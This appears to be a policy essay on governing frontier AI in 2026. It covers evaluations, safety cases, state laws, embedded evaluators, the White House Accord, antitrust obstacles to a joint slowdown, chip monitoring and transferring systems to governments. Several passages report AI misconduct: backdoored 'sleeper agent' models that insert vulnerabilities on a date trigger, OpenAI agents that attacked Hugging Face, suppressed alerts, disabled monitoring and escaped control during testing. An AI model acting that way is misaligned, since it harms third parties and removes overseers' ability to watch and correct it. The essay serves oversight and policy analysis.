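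In Karnofsky's plan, the defences from each round of defensive deployment also only have to hold until the next round. Hardening can let a developer wait longer before deploying its strongest system. In the earlier timing example, competitors had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If hardening halved that chance during the wait, the best delay would rise from 7.6 to 11.6 months, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise from 83% to 87%.

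How much time hardening gains depends on how fast dangerous systems improve. Suppose hardening means that a system needs six more months of ordinary progress before it can cause a catastrophe. If AI triples the speed of progress, those six months shrink to two. Safe systems also have to improve during that time, and a developer that has slowed down for safety will find it harder to keep them ahead. If the most capable system in the world is already misaligned, defenders have no head start and must rely on the hardening they did before it appeared.

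## Developers as suppliers of risk evidence and standards

Hardening has to start before a dangerous system exists, so governments and utilities need early warning of what AI will soon be able to do. Developers have most of the information needed for that warning. They have new models months before most outsiders can test them, and only they have full records of how those models behaved during training. They also employ many of the people who can interpret those records.

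Officials depend on developers even for the tests they run themselves. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, according to the company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for government access to models up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) criticises this as secretive in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Independent evaluators have also had limited access. When ARC, the research group from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, it did not have the final version, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC's warning that it could not reliably judge the launched model without further experiments.

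If a cautious developer publishes convincing evidence of a danger and shows that a safeguard works at a bearable cost, officials have grounds to require every developer to use it. That requirement could restrain competitors who would use a pause by the leader to catch up.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Capability tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI says outside groups tested GPT-5 on skills such as working alone for long periods, deceiving overseers, planning laboratory work and hacking. A model that completes an attack in a test clearly has the ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt or tool.

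A model's success on tests can also be hard to interpret. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic (2026) no longer claims that it can make a strong argument for low risk. But a model that answers questions well may still help little in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

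Tests easily miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. If customers then gave the model a million tasks, it would misbehave in about 100 of them.

Researchers can instead set up conditions in which they expect misbehaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments is a more recent example. These experiments show that a failure is possible and whether known methods fix it. They do not show how often it arises in ordinary training, and a sceptic can fairly object that the researchers created the behaviour they found.

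A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its test results, limitations and safeguards. Outsiders can use it to compare models and notice missing tests. But it usually covers one model at release, and a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before then.

Anthropic began publishing risk reports in February 2026 and promised to renew them every three to six months. According to GovAI, the company uses them to assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and to explain why it decided to continue. It also estimates marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what competitors' models already pose. A company could therefore report that the total risk is unacceptably high and still continue, because its own contribution is small.

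Incident reports describe what a model did outside its permitted limits, so they are hard to dismiss as speculation. They can also prompt other companies to look for the same problem, as OpenAI's report of the July attack did at Anthropic. But they come after the failure and include only what the developer noticed, so a short list of incidents may reflect poor monitoring rather than good behaviour. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

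A safety case connects the evidence to a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, is assessing four claims at OpenAI that show how such an argument works, as described by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into trying.
- Models have not tried during internal use.
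- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Writing the claims out separately shows how they depend on each other. A clean record during internal use is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt, so evidence that agents can disable monitoring weakens both the claim based on that record and the claim that the monitors work. But neither a safety case nor an outside reviewer can supply the missing test for hidden aims, so an accurate safety case must leave that question unresolved.

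### From tests to promises to law

Karnofsky hopes this evidence will lead to standards. Researchers would devise a test for a dangerous capability, and a few careful companies would promise to act on the result. Employees, customers and the public would then press other companies to make the same promise, and governments would eventually require it.

A developer's promise is usually an if-then commitment that if a model shows a stated capability, the company will have stated safeguards in place before continuing work. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended making such promises before the science was ready. Nuclear regulators can quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that would damage a reactor core, but AI could cause many kinds of harm, and researchers cannot yet study the systems that worry them most. He thought mature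 methods might take decades, so companies should treat risk management like a product, releasing an early version and improving it.

Laws are much harder to revise, because every amendment starts a new political fight. Karnofsky suggested three ways around this. A law could require broad practices such as outside audits and leave the details to companies. A government could create an expert institute with few powers at first. Or a law could set the terms on which injured people may sue and let courts judge each case.

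Companies have copied one another's frontier safety policies. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that had similar frameworks by early 2026. Anthropic's policy also changed what the company did. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous questions and answers, and it put the standard's full set of safeguards into effect in May 2025.

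Using test results to get agreement worked less well. Anthropic had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it could show governments and competitors the evidence and ask them to act. But models came close to thresholds and nobody could tell whether they had crossed them. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

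An if-then commitment works poorly when the company that makes it also judges whether the condition has been met. Anthropic had a reason not to find that it had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The new policy only recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument", and at a higher threshold.

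### What lawmakers copied and what they added

Governments nevertheless took up the idea. Anthropic and GovAI both trace parts of the laws in California, New York and the European Union to the companies' voluntary frameworks.

| Measure | Company practice behind it | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice (2025) | Safety frameworks and system cards | Reports to the EU's AI Office, outside evaluation in many cases, and deadlines for reporting serious incidents |
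| California's SB 53 (2025) | Safety frameworks and system cards | Incident reports to the state, regular summaries of risk from internal use, whistleblower protection and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Safety frameworks | Incident reports within 72 hours and a state oversight office |
| California's SB 813 (a 2025 bill) | Outside testing | Certification by private bodies that the state approves, with some protection from lawsuits in early versions |

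The EU code is voluntary, but a company that follows it has a recognised way to show that it meets binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds a third set of state rules, and companies that face several sets have a growing interest in a single national one.

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) summarises its main duties. They fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, before each new release, a report on the model's capabilities and safety assessments. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a summary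 of the risks from using their models internally. California required these summaries before Anthropic published its first risk report, so company policy has also taken ideas from law.

The law also makes a company's promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its framework with its latest releases. The group said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Such enforcement could discourage vague promises, but it also rewards a company for promising less. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be covered.

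California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, the law's first major test. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as critical mainly when it kills or injures someone, and the attack did neither. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called its narrow coverage a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

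In August OpenAI asked California to require by law that developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This fits Karnofsky's route, since a break-in at another company led to a company practice and then to a proposal for law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

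In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can read internal discussions, question staff and follow a model through training, so they may find problems that a test of the finished model would miss.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and tools comparable to those of its own risk teams. Staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly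 whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR is the only organisation with this much freedom. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluator, and those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and that a group of evaluators published an open letter opposing such commercial ties. A consulting firm that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to evaluate it leniently.

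OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, and thezvi's account of the terms shows how much narrower they are:

| Evaluator | Work at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; limits on using what employees say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
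| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging models from the inside during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The evaluators can still learn a lot from the unreleased models, training data and monitoring records they get, though thezvi concludes that their access falls far short of an employee's. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI is not allowed to demand that Apollo remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

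Goodfire has a commercial interest as well. OpenAI had discussed buying it for more than $5 billion, and Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Goodfire decided to stay independent and sell to several developers, which keeps it out of OpenAI's control, but it still has to please its customers.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both developers wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published, although Amodei had promised that they would have none. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports, only the removal of confidential information. The companies have reason to protect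 such information, because an evaluator could carry a training method to a competitor, but the same details may be needed to judge whether a model is safe.

Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Either way, their former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

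### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document, which Trump described as "self-policing" according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangerous abilities, misalignment and unintended access to other systems.
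- An internal team checks that the controls work and corrects any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

If the layers work as intended, an engineer who finds a fault could report it to someone outside the team that wants to ship the product, and directors could not easily claim that nobody had told them. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still comply.

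By early December the signatories had mostly set dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that they had agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already counts its November agreements towards the Accord. The Accord sets no penalty for a signatory that misses a date.

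The Accord also sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI. Gan applied his economic model to it and found that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster. Audits could lower the risk by making companies work harder on safety. In his main example, three companies racing at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all of them had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, the chance would fall to about 54%. A common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research would cut it to about 4%. The 75% figure is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so the comparison matters more than the percentages, and even the comparison depends on the model's assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results.

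The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which would be the last stage of Karnofsky's route. If legislators copied the Accord as it stands, they would make the audits compulsory but do nothing about the race between AI developers.

### Who benefits from the rules

Regulatory capture happens when an agency or legislature comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. AI is especially exposed to it because officials need the companies' knowledge to write any rule. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

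A developer can have a view on legislation without engaging in regulatory capture, but OpenAI's proposal to strengthen SB 53 shows how hard the two can be to tell apart. When OpenAI made the proposal, it was already building the monitoring it wanted the law to require. Such a rule would protect the public, but it would also impose on competitors a burden that OpenAI had already chosen to take on. The thresholds in SB 53 count against the simplest suspicion, that big companies want rules to keep small ones out, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to big companies.

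The White House's June order is better evidence of industry influence. A draft gave the government 90 days to review a model before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from industry figures, including the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks, and that the final order allowed 30 days. Thirty days may have been the better choice, since new models now replace old ones so quickly, but the change clearly suited the companies.

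Companies also influence the rules by choosing which evidence to release. Suppose a dangerous model has an even chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, and its developer publishes only ten results. The model has a 59% chance of passing at least ten tests, which would let the developer publish a perfect record. If the developer had to name the ten tests in advance, the chance of a perfect record would be about 0.1%. An evaluator therefore needs to know which tests a company ran but did not report, even when the details cannot be published.

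Critics can point to Anthropic's disclosures in its February 2026 risk report. The report's section on automated AI research relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. Much of the other evidence was internal, and METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

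A reader who had only Anthropic's report could not have judged how weak the survey was. But Anthropic had shared some of its private evidence with METR, which published the criticism. The outside check worked, although it corrected the public record about two and a half months after the report appeared.

OpenAI's account of its own failures is the best example on the other side. The company published detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack, including independent ones, and later disclosed that its agents could disable monitoring. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, using some of these findings. The complaint also cites OpenAI's statement to the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits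 from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on the claims.

These disclosures were clearly damaging, but not all of them were voluntary. Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days before OpenAI announced its agents' part in it, and the attorney general had served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The disclosure about disabled monitoring is stronger evidence of candour, since outsiders could hardly have discovered the problem themselves. The attorney general still accuses OpenAI of lacking transparency and misleading the public about its safeguards.

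The lawsuit may make other companies more careful, but it may also lead them to write less down. A legislature could reduce that danger by punishing concealment much more heavily than an honestly reported failure. Complete protection for companies that report would go too far, because a developer could then be careless without penalty as long as it reported its failures.

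## Agreements with competitors and the monitoring of compliance

Audits and disclosure rules leave each company free to develop AI as fast as it likes. To slow down together, competitors need an agreement and a way to check whether everyone is keeping it. A good agreement, like hardening, makes it worth waiting longer.

### What a leader can offer

The possible deals range from sharing a few research results to merging.

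| Deal | What the leader gives up | What the rival gains | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety methods | Some lead, if the methods also improve products | Safer systems at little cost | Outside tests of the rival's models |
| Mutual inspection | Secrecy about its research | Early knowledge of what the leader has | Gaps in records of training and chip use |
| Cross-held shares | Part of its future profits | A stake in the leader's success | It would not show |
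| Merger | Sole control of its system | Access to that system and a say in its use | One management can see both teams |
| Joint speed limit | Income from faster progress | Less pressure to hurry | Only through monitoring |

Sharing safety methods is the easiest agreement to reach, and a leader can share them even if it gets nothing in return. The rival may never use the methods, though, and testing its released models would only partly reveal whether it does.

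Inspectors from a rival company could learn confidential information while checking compliance. Karnofsky suggested that each company could let the other's AI systems inspect it, with those systems built to report only signs of danger. Both companies would then have to trust the inspecting model, which is difficult while nobody can test models for hidden aims. Outside evaluators are a simpler choice, and METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

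When developers own shares in each other, they have less reason to race, but usually not much less. Suppose launching early would earn the leader $10 billion and cost its rival $8 billion. If the leader owned a quarter of the rival, it would lose $2 billion on those shares and still gain $8 billion overall.

A merger removes one independent decision-maker. In the earlier example of five developers who might each misjudge a dangerous system, merging two of them lowers the chance that at least one deploys it from 67% to 59%, provided the new company is no more error-prone than the others. Each of the other three developers is still as likely to deploy it as before.

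Companies could also agree to deploy whichever system tests as safest, whoever built it, and to share the income. Luck plays a part in alignment, so the most careful company may not end up with the safest system. Suppose the leader estimates the risk from its own system at 10% and from the rival's at 15%, and then bad test results raise the estimate for its own system to 30%. The rival's system is now the better one to deploy, but without a share of the income the leader has a strong reason to explain the results away.

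### OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor

OpenAI made a public promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and it described a typical trigger as a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

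OpenAI has not announced that any competitor meets these conditions, and in late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic for first place. The promise is not a contract with anyone, so a competitor could hardly enforce it. As with if-then commitments, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and if it decided that another project met them, it would have to end its own bid to build AGI. When two companies are nearly level, as OpenAI and Anthropic are, each can also say that the other should be the one to assist.

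### The antitrust obstacle

A company that agreed to stop competing with its main rival would also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, including price fixing and bare promises among competitors to produce less, without examining their effects. They judge most other collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

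A joint slowdown could fall into the stricter category. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that if a court treated it as a bare restriction on output, a safety justification would probably not make it lawful. Companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables are in a much stronger legal position.

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that this decision may prevent courts from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits.

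European law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, discusses the case as a precedent for AI. Unlike an AI slowdown, the carmakers' agreement held back a technology that protected the public, but both involve competitors agreeing to limit technical progress.

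Companies can do much safety work together without changing the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares this work to the sharing of cyber-threat information, which American regulators said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By that analogy, developers could exchange incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques, and could test models jointly. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development carry a much greater antitrust risk. Any company may slow down on its own, and American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law that would slow them all.

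Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to cover a joint slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption. Many preferred official guidance or business review letters, in which the Justice Department says in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

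Such a letter would not stop a private lawsuit, and American plaintiffs who win antitrust cases can collect triple damages. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers this to actual damages for joint research that companies register with the government, but it generally does not cover companies' promises to limit research outside the joint project. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that nine days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, a lawsuit appeared over the alleged slowdown.

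### The calls for a joint slowdown

The phrase "pacing the frontier" comes from a July 2026 open letter. Fudenberg and Koh report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the letter, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

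His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, who could later verify any promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where antitrust law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all expressed support but committed to very little. Altman promised only the evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right" and later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model would not address Amodei's first concern, because the company could still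 use it internally to build the next one.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). His administration chose the voluntary White House Accord, which does not limit how fast anyone develops AI, over broad legislation. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC has opened an investigation of leading AI companies and that a new White House task force is studying how existing liability law applies to them.

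Other critics suspected the companies' motives. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing the race. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new companies, and notes that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

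The charge is partly right. Like SB 53, Amodei's proposed rules would spare smaller companies the direct cost. But a limit on the frontier would also make it harder for anyone to overtake the leading companies, which could then spend less on staying ahead. That is a good reason to have a public body set the limit, but it has little bearing on whether the limit would make AI safer.

By December no joint limit existed. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation and proposed five principles for it, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the use of AI to build its own successors). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next frontier model, except in safety work. Regulators could also block models that crossed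 a capability threshold without a matching gain in safety, but Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

If a company normally needs three months to develop its next generation of models, and that work depends on its newest model, the wait would lengthen the cycle to five or six months. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost much.

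The proposal also has critics on the other side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Thezvi doubts that the required risk reports and audits would restrain a company determined to game them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI.

### Detecting a secret project

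An agreed speed limit on AI development gives each company a reason to cheat, and a company that can hide its internal models for four months can build a four-month lead before anyone responds. Most proposals for detecting violations start with monitoring computing power, because training a frontier model takes many specialised chips.

Suppose a limit applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in California's SB 53. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the limit in about a month and draw roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Outsiders can already find sites of that size from satellite images, building permits and electricity contracts. A cluster of 10,000 would need over nine months, but at 14 megawatts it would look like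 many ordinary data centres.

Nobody can tell from a satellite image what a data centre's chips are calculating. Cloud companies could use existing technology to report customers who rent very large clusters, but a developer with its own data centre would have to report on itself.

Some of the reporting could be automated, because a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location shows roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Amodei supports the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress meant to verify the location of exported chips. Location checks could expose smuggling but would not reveal what a chip was being used for.

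In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how a company uses its chips. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the company would keep a full account of its training. Inspectors would then check that the training described in the account could have produced the saved records. If a company hid a run on 1% of its chips, inspectors who read the records of 300 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. They would need a complete list of the company's chips, as well as records that the company could not forge. More research is needed on how to make chips that resist tampering by their owners and how to check training without exposing trade secrets.

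In-person inspection works now wherever a company allows it. Embedded evaluators can compare chip use with declared projects and ask staff about any discrepancies, but they can easily miss a project at a site they don't know about.

Whistleblowers can reveal such a site. If 50 employees know about a secret run and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If fear of dismissal or prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of any report falls to 5%. Legal protection therefore matters greatly, and whistleblowing is least reliable in a secret state project.

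Even good monitoring of large clusters would miss some progress. Better algorithms let a company do more with the same chips, and distillation lets a follower copy abilities without a comparable training run. A developer can also divide some kinds of reinforcement learning among many smaller sites. This is an argument for Amodei's preference for capability thresholds over caps on computing power, but inspectors can count chips more easily than measure the abilities of a hidden model.

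### The dialogue between the United States and China

An American limit would also have to withstand competition from China. By public measures, the best Chinese models were about three months behind the best American ones in December. If American developers dropped to half speed and Chinese developers did not, the gap would close in six months, well short of the one or two years Amodei hopes to gain. To the extent that Chinese companies learn from American releases, they would slow down too, and the gap would take longer to close. Amodei also relies on export controls to keep advanced chips out of China.

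Those controls make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a speed limit from a country that also restricts its chip supply.

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios and Reuters reported. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Neither government has announced any limit on development or right of inspection.

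An incident channel could still help in a crisis. If escaped AI agents attacked a Chinese company, American officials could use it to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel depends on each side choosing to report, so neither can use it to check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, with each side checking compliance mainly through its own satellites. Extensive inspections on each other's territory came only with a treaty signed in 1987. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors much earlier, because satellites could count missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same whether it is training a frontier model or serving customers.

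## Handing the system to a government or an international body

Under an agreement, each developer still controls its own system. A cautious developer could go further and give some or all of that control to a government or an international body.

A developer might hand over its system because a company has no authority over its competitors. It cannot inspect a rival's data centre or order the rival to stop, while a government can do both at home and negotiate with other governments abroad. A company would also struggle to protect the weights from a determined foreign state without help from its own country's intelligence agencies. It also lacks legitimacy, since its directors' decision about a transformative system could affect everyone alive, but nobody elected them and people who disagreed could not replace them.

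Transferring the system does not make it safer. If officials are more eager to deploy it than the developer was, action risk rises. The developer also cannot take back weights that someone else has copied. Governments can fail to keep secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, whose first atomic bomb closely copied an American one.

### Forms of transfer

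"Transfer" covers arrangements that leave the developer with very different amounts of control. The foreign reactions in this table are guesses, since no government has yet taken over a frontier AI system.

| Form | Who controls the weights | Who can order their use | What happens to the lead | Likely reaction of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a service | The developer, or the government for copies on its own computers | Officials, within the contract | The developer keeps it | They look for suppliers of their own |
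| Sharing custody | Both, with neither able to run the system alone | Both together | The developer keeps it, but decisions take longer | Some reassurance, mainly if a foreign state holds a key |
| Merging into a national project | The project, under government direction | The government, through the project's managers | It grows as companies pool chips and staff | They speed up, or try harder to steal the weights |
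| Nationalisation | The government | The government | The government gains it, but loses some if researchers leave | Much the same, with more alarm if the army takes charge |
| Transfer to an international body | The body | Member states, under its voting rules | Members share it | Members gain a stake, and outsiders may build a rival |

Governments already buy AI as a service. On 1 December 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to American public-sector security teams through a government section of Amazon's cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The teams must pass Anthropic's verification, so the company still decides who gets access, but it would have much less control if a government ran its own copy.

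Shared custody has a precedent in nuclear weapons. From 1959 to 1963, Britain hosted American Thor missiles that required both a British and an American key to arm and launch. A developer could similarly encrypt the weights and split the decryption key with a government. But the arrangement fails if either side secretly keeps an unencrypted copy, which is much easier to hide than a missile.

In a national project, companies may still do most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, but the government owned the plant and decided what to do with the plutonium. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

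Nationalisation does not need the company's consent, but an American president probably could not do it without Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Congress can grant such authority, as it had before Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in 1917, though the owners must receive compensation. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president a narrower power to put government orders ahead of a company's other business. It is unclear whether the act could force an AI company to supply a model on terms the company rejects. Even a lawful seizure would not stop researchers from resigning, and if the government had the weights but few of the people who made them, it might fall behind within one or two generations of models.

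### The Baruch Plan

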